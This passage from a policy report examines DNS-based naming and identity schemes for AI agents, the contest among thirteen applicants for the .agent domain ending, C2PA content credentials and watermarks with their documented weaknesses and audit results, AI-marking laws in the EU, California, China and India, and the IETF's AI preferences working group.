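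In the United States, the standards agency NIST has focused on how organisations can use methods like these. One of its centres published a concept paper in early 2026 on using existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents and control their access, and NIST also asked for public comments on securing agents. Courtney and colleagues cite this request and the EU's AI Act as signs that verifiable agent identity will become mandatory. That seems premature, because a request for comments imposes no requirements. The Act does require telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, but that is different from naming the system's owner.

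### Who would profit

The people proposing DNS-based identity know the DNS well, and many of their employers earn money from it. GoDaddy, the largest domain registrar, helped write ANS and supports DNS-AID. Verisign runs .com. Noss used to run Tucows, a large registrar, and Jeftovic works at easyDNS, another registrar. DNSid came from Identity Digital, which says the domain endings it runs have more than 34 million names. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that Identity Digital turned the work into a separate company, Known, in September 2026. Vint Cerf, who has called for neutral registries of agent IDs, had joined the project's advisory board in July.

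A design can be good even if its designers stand to gain commercially, as the companies that started Unicode expected to. Commercial interest matters most where a technical choice would increase sales, and DNSid contains an example. Ihsanullah allows an owner to put many agents under one existing domain, but considers the arrangement strongest when each agent has its own domain. A company with 10,000 agents could name them all under its existing domain at almost no cost, while separate domains at $10 each would cost $100,000 a year. The technical argument for separate domains is that they keep one agent's records and reputation apart from another's. But a buyer should ask how much that separation is worth before accepting the seller's advice.

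The developers of ANS and DNS-AID have responded to such concerns by moving their projects to the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID as a project in May and announced plans in June to do the same with ANS. By the time ANS formally joined on 10 November, the April draft at the IETF had expired. According to GoDaddy's summary, carried in 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026), ANS now has a technical steering committee, a specification in seven documents and eleven supporting organisations. The supporters include Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce, so interest extends beyond companies that sell domains. As with MCP and A2A, the move stops the original developer from taking the standard back but leaves most of the work to companies with products to sell.

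ANS is also immature. According to CircleID, a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that the sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration. Mock cryptography is acceptable in a prototype but would not secure a payment system. The developers may have replaced it since, but companies should check before relying on the software.

Supporters reply that the DNS already works at global scale. The Linux Foundation puts its traffic at more than 100 million queries a second. Infoblox and GoDaddy add that network operators know how to run it and it reaches practically every device on the internet. This is a strong argument against building a new naming system, which would have to persuade all those operators to adopt it.

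The DNS's record is weaker evidence for the systems built on top of it. Looking up a name is easy compared with registering each new version of an agent. Courtney and colleagues set a capacity target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority, or 24,000 a day. A single company that updated 10,000 agents daily would use more than 40 percent of that. Authorities could build larger systems, and there could be many authorities, but that record is little evidence of how well they would handle the load. Most domains also lack DNSSEC signatures, which the Silver check, DNS-AID and Groundmark all need.

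Wei Chen, an Infoblox executive, also argues from history, saying that the DNS replaced a central directory with a system anyone could join. That is true of the levels where companies manage their own names, but the top of the DNS is still one list with one maintainer. The DNS is therefore a good model for sharing the work of managing names, but it doesn't show that a naming system can do without a central authority.

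### Thirteen applicants for one ending

The contest for .agent raises the question of central authority more directly, because only one registry can run it. In October 2026, ICANN revealed that 13 applicants had asked for .agent, more than the ten companies in Coleman's news report. They included OpenAI, Meta, Google's registry company and the Agent Community Foundation, the community bid that Esther Dyson advises. Fewer may remain in the contest, because applicants could switch to a replacement name after seeing their competition.

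The Agent Community Foundation may have an advantage because ICANN's rules let an applicant that represents a defined community ask for a community priority evaluation. An applicant that passes beats the ordinary applicants without outbidding them. The evaluators consider whether the community exists, how closely the name matches it, who would be allowed to register and how much support the application has.

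These tests were hard to pass in the 2012 round, when an applicant needed 14 points out of 16. People who build and use AI agents are a large and loosely connected group, and "agent" is also an ordinary word for people who sell houses, arrange travel or represent actors. An estate agent with no interest in AI might reasonably want a .agent name. The foundation can show that many people support it, but it may have more trouble showing that "agent" refers specifically to the AI agent community.

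If no community applicant wins priority, ICANN holds an auction among the remaining qualified applicants. The price rises until only one bidder is left, and the money goes to ICANN. This favors whoever can earn the most from the domain or can best afford to lose money on it. OpenAI, Meta and Google could all easily outbid a new foundation. An auction can identify the company that values .agent most, but that company might value it highly because it expects to charge high prices, which would not benefit its customers.

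In the 2012 round, applicants could settle such contests privately, often by holding their own auction and sharing the winner's payment among the losers. If 13 companies did this for .agent and the winner paid $24 million, each of the 12 losers would receive $2 million, almost nine times the current application fee of $227,000. Such payments gave people a reason to apply for endings they never intended to run. ICANN has banned private settlements in the new round, so a losing applicant can no longer recover its money by agreeing to withdraw. The ban should discourage speculation, but it also rules out some sensible compromises, such as rivals agreeing after the deadline to run the ending together.

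Objections are open until March 2027. People can object that a proposed ending is too similar to another, infringes their legal rights, violates widely accepted principles of public order, or faces substantial opposition from the community it targets. Outside experts decide these cases. Governments can raise concerns separately, as they did over earlier proposals such as .amazon. An association of estate agents could in principle object to a bid that reserved .agent for software, though it would have to show that this would harm its members. With so many steps left, a winner is unlikely soon.

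### What the winner would control

The winning registry could set the wholesale price of .agent names, decide which checks registrants must pass and suspend names that break its rules. ICANN's standard contract for new endings has no price cap. But ICANN is not allowing applicants in this round to keep a generic word entirely for their own use, so OpenAI could not win .agent and reserve every name for its own agents.

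A registry can also impose technical conditions. Google did this with .app by putting the whole ending on a list that browsers check before connecting to a site. Browsers that use the list open .app sites only over an encrypted connection. The registry for .agent could, for example, require every name to have a DNSid or ANS record, or adopt Dyson's proposal for liability insurance. The hotel could then answer more of its questions than it could from the name alone.

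The .agent registry would have no control over agents with names outside .agent. ANS, DNSid and the other proposals work under any domain ending, so a company could keep its agent at agent.harbourhotel.example and never pay the registry. It also would not write MCP or A2A, decide what a customer has authorised or determine who is liable in court.

The experience of .bank suggests that strict registration rules alone do not make a domain ending essential. Only verified banks and related organisations can register under .bank, which opened in 2015, yet most banks still use other endings. Customers already know their bank's address and have little reason to look for .bank.

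Software could change this faster than customers would. If ChatGPT, Google's shopping tools or a large payment company accepted only agents with .agent names, businesses would have to buy those names whether or not their own customers cared. OpenAI and Google therefore differ from an ordinary registry company, because either could run .agent and also influence demand for it. ICANN's contract would govern how the winner runs the registry, but not which agents the winner's AI products accept.

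## Content provenance: the standard, its uptake and the law

OpenAI and Google, two of the bidders for .agent, also sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes Content Credentials, the leading standard for recording where pictures, videos and sound came from. A company gains little by attaching a record unless other companies keep it and show it to users, so the standard depends on the kind of cooperation that email addresses in non-Latin scripts have mostly not received.

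### From an image generator to a reader

Suppose Leo asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street in Porto. If every company along the way supports the standard, C2PA expects roughly the following:

1. The generator writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One gives the date and another identifies an AI system as the source. The generator also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
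2. It bundles these into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate ties the key to the generator. The signed bundle, called a content credential, goes inside the picture's file.
3. Leo brightens the sky in a photo editor. The editor checks the old credential, lists the original picture as an "ingredient", and signs a new claim with its own key.
4. Leo posts the picture on a social media platform, which reads the credential, keeps it with the file and adds an AI label.
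5. A reader clicks the label. The reader's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list, a list of issuers that C2PA accepts. If everything matches, the reader learns that an AI tool made the picture and an editor changed it.

The credential identifies the camera or program that made a picture, and it includes Leo's name only if he uses an optional extension. This protects someone who films police violence, but it also means that a reader usually doesn't learn who made the picture.

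Gaps in the history are common. If Leo crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the second program's signature implicitly covers a crop that the history doesn't record.

### What a watermark adds

A screenshot of Leo's picture contains no credential, and most platforms drop the credential when they make their own copy of an upload. A watermark often survives copying because it is in the picture itself, as a faint pattern that software can detect but people can't see.

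A watermark can show that a particular company's AI tools made or altered a picture. Google's SynthID does this, and OpenAI has adopted it too, according to EBU (2026), the European association of public broadcasters. A watermark can also carry a pointer to a copy of the credential in online storage. If a neighbour posts a screenshot of Leo's flood picture, the reader's software could then recover the picture's whole history, provided someone still runs the storage.

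Watermarks also fail. The EBU reports that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, and that Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Most detectors recognise only their own company's marks, so a reader who doubts an image may have to try several detectors.

A missing mark therefore proves very little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing credentials would stop being worthwhile only if people treated every unmarked picture as suspect, which would be fair only if genuine pictures had credentials too. C2PA's own answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe", which is honest but not much help to someone trying to judge a particular picture.

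A credential or watermark on a picture of a flood doesn't prove that the flood happened. If someone photographs an AI picture on a good monitor, the camera can accurately record that it took a photograph. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) sensibly concludes that credentials and watermarks are evidence of how someone produced a file, and that the event and the caption need separate checking.

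### Faults in the checks

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested the standard and the tools that check credentials. They had no complaint about the underlying cryptography, but they found serious faults in how the standard uses it:

- The signed data do not refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without detection. An old flood could be given a recent date.
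- Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location outside the protected part of the file, so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and an approved tool displayed it without a warning.
- Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved tool still called the signature valid and another called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
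- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, explains that a trusted timestamp shows that a certificate was valid when the tool signed the file. Software then doesn't have to contact an outside service each time someone views a picture. This is good for privacy, but it doesn't help when a fault is discovered late, because forgeries signed before the certificate was revoked also have valid timestamps.

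Krawetz created a competing system called SEAL, so he isn't neutral, but anyone can repeat these tests. C2PA adopted some of the group's suggestions in January 2026 but none in its April version. For now, a credential gives journalists a useful lead, but it is weak evidence in court.

### Who decides which signers to trust

C2PA is a project under the Linux Foundation, like the agent protocols MCP and A2A. When Google joined the steering committee in February 2024, C2PA listed the other members as Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Meta and OpenAI joined later, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok, previously an ordinary member, had joined the committee too. The committee therefore includes companies whose products generate AI images and companies that decide whether to label them.

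According to Kaptur, a trade publication on digital images, signers once had to do little more than email in a certificate to join an interim trust list. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. A new product must now pass C2PA's conformance programme before an approved issuer can sell its maker a signing certificate. C2PA thus controls both which issuers are approved and which products they may serve.

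Kaptur calls the programme's requirements stringent. Golaszewski and colleagues object that C2PA relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine a product's functions or source code. Both descriptions could be accurate, but strict requirements are of limited use if nobody tests whether products meet them.

This power resembles a domain registry's, but it is weaker. Only one registry can run .org, and a charity without a domain has no address there. A camera maker that C2PA rejects can still sell cameras, and its customers can still publish their pictures. Several trust lists can also coexist, since a picture doesn't need a unique name. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps its own list of verified news publishers. But two readers with different lists may get different results for the same picture.

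The power to decide which signers are trusted would grow if platforms or governments began to penalise pictures from unrecognised signers. A volunteer who writes a free photo editor can use the standard without paying royalties, but the editor's signatures will not count as trusted until the editor passes the programme. ICANN's applicants can at least challenge a refusal before an independent panel, and signers would need something similar if their livelihoods came to depend on the list.

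SEAL avoids a central list by putting the signer's public key in the DNS, much as Groundmark does for agents. Anyone with a domain can sign, so nobody can shut out either the volunteer or a fraudster.

An ISO committee has been working on an international version of Content Credentials, ISO 22144. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues still described Content Credentials as an industry effort rather than an international standard. ISO approval would give national standards bodies a say over the format, as they have over Unicode's characters, but probably not over the trust list.

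### Audits of what platforms keep and show

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, October 2025) describes a test in which journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a credential, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

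A larger audit that month had a similar result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

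| Platform | Share of AI items labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram (images) | 14% |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some of the improvement came from the AI tools, because Google had begun to attach credentials more consistently, which gave platforms more to read. Meta didn't seem to attach them to pictures from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Like email addresses in non-Latin scripts, credentials can fail if any one system along the way doesn't support them.

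Platforms also differ in how much they show. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) traced an AI image, created with a credential in February 2026, across several sites. LinkedIn displayed an icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the label appeared after the person posting the image disclosed that it was AI-generated, which someone trying to deceive people would not do.

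These audits probably overstate how well the system works, because they used well-known tools whose makers had promised to mark their output. They also don't measure how often platforms label real photographs as AI. Platforms' own totals don't show how accurate or complete the labelling is. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items, but that figure includes labels added by users, and the company's announcement gave no total number of AI items to compare it with.

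Nobody appears to have counted how many AI systems attach credentials. *AI Watermarking* (2026) described the marking of AI output in June as limited but growing, and most common for images.

### Laws in Europe, California, China and India

Governments have started to require some of what companies had promised. The main duties are these:

| Place | Who has to act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
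| China | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden marks; platforms check uploads | 1 September 2025 |
| India | AI services and large platforms | Label synthetic media; platforms check what users declare | 20 February 2026 |
| EU | AI companies | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026; for systems already on sale, 2 December 2026 |
| California | AI companies with over a million monthly users | Add hidden marks and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
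| California | Large platforms | Keep provenance data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The article also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it doesn't require platforms to preserve the marks on what their users upload.

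A code of practice from June 2026 sets out how to comply. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, the code calls for at least two techniques for most content because no single one is good enough. IPTC (2026) lists them as digitally signed metadata (data attached to the file) and an invisible watermark. Companies that sign the code must also offer a free way to detect their output. By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors work together, so that a reader doesn't have to try each one.

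The code doesn't name C2PA, but the IPTC thinks only C2PA's standard fits the code's description of signed metadata. That may be too strong, since SEAL also signs files. But most large companies will probably use Content Credentials, which would give a private group's trust list a role in complying with public law.

Companies must obey Article 50 whether or not they sign the voluntary code. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and may face more requests for information. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking AI output, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok, were not on the list.

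Companies, academics and civil society groups took part in drafting the code, which the Commission calls a multi-stakeholder process. But the Commission and a board of EU member states had to approve the result, so governments had the final say, unlike at the IETF or ICANN.

China's rules deal more directly with missing marks. If a file has no hidden mark, the platform must label it as possibly synthetic when the user declares it AI-made, and as suspected synthetic when the platform finds signs of AI. This covers the screenshot of Leo's flood, which a system based only on credentials would miss, but it relies on detection software that makes mistakes.

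### Has compulsion worked?

Companies founded C2PA in 2021, and more than four years of voluntary effort produced the results that The Washington Post and Indicator found in October 2025. Companies had made some progress by March 2026, before the European and Californian duties began, but they already knew the dates and may have been preparing.

Companies did more around the deadlines. OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all released public detectors in 2026, and Indicator found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI once developed a way to watermark text and decided not to use it, but that Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text when the EU's duties began.

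Compliance was poor at first. That August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies that had enough users for California's law to apply. The testers could not find a dedicated public detector for seven of them. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own AI tool. The testers looked soon after the duties began, so some of the missing detectors may have been late.

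The law has therefore probably done more in a few months to get AI output marked than voluntary promises had. There is less evidence that readers see more labels, because most of the failures in the audits happened on platforms, and California's duty on platforms hasn't started yet. Repeating Indicator's audit in 2027, from accounts inside and outside California, would be a good test of whether the law makes the difference. Auditing Chinese and Indian platforms, whose duties are older, would also help.

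### Publishers, AI companies and the IETF

Credentials record what has happened to a file, but publishers also want to attach instructions about how AI companies may use it. In January 2025 the IETF chartered the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to write a common vocabulary for these instructions and define a way to attach them to web content.

Suppose a local newspaper is willing to appear in search results but doesn't want AI companies to train models on its articles. Under the August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the newspaper would publish "train-ai=n, search=y". If another statement about the same article conflicts, the more restrictive preference normally applies for each use. A contract between the newspaper and an AI company can override both statements.

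AIPREF was supposed to finish by the end of August 2025. That July, a smaller design team met for two days, and its chairs saw reasonable consensus with two issues left, according to *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) by Open Future, a think tank that employs one of the draft's editors. When the chairs asked the whole group for final comments in September, several participants raised fundamental objections, and the group had to rethink its approach.

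One objection was that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a newspaper that refused "AI" might disappear from search without meaning to. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes a proposed solution that lets publishers state preferences about training, search and "AI output", meaning answers an AI system produces from their articles.

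The last of these matters most to many publishers, because a reader who gets a summary from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site. AI companies have the opposite interest. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the draft, and Mark Nottingham, one of its chairs, told an IETF meeting that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them (IETF, 2026).

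The August draft has only two categories left, training and search. The newspaper's "search=y" permits links and short excerpts. It neither permits nor forbids summaries, so the newspaper's preference about them counts as "unknown". The group has made the vocabulary easier to agree on by leaving out the use that publishers and AI companies disagree about most.

AIPREF has missed its deadlines. The new date for sending the documents to the IETF's steering group was August 2026, but on 19 August the editors published a draft with a warning that none of it reflected consensus. In October, Flanagan still described the work as under way. The delay fits Simcoe's finding that standards take longer when participants have more money at stake, though the objection about search also exposed a real flaw. Fixing that flaw would not settle how publishers and AI companies should divide the value of an article.

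Nobody would have to follow a finished standard. The group's charter, on IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes technical enforcement and auditing, and leaves crawler authentication to others, such as Web Bot Auth. Keller and Thomson state that recipients of a preference can choose whether to follow it. Courts and legislators could change that. EU copyright law already lets publishers reserve their rights against text and data mining in machine-readable form, and a common vocabulary would make it harder for an AI company to argue that it had not understood a publisher's reservation.
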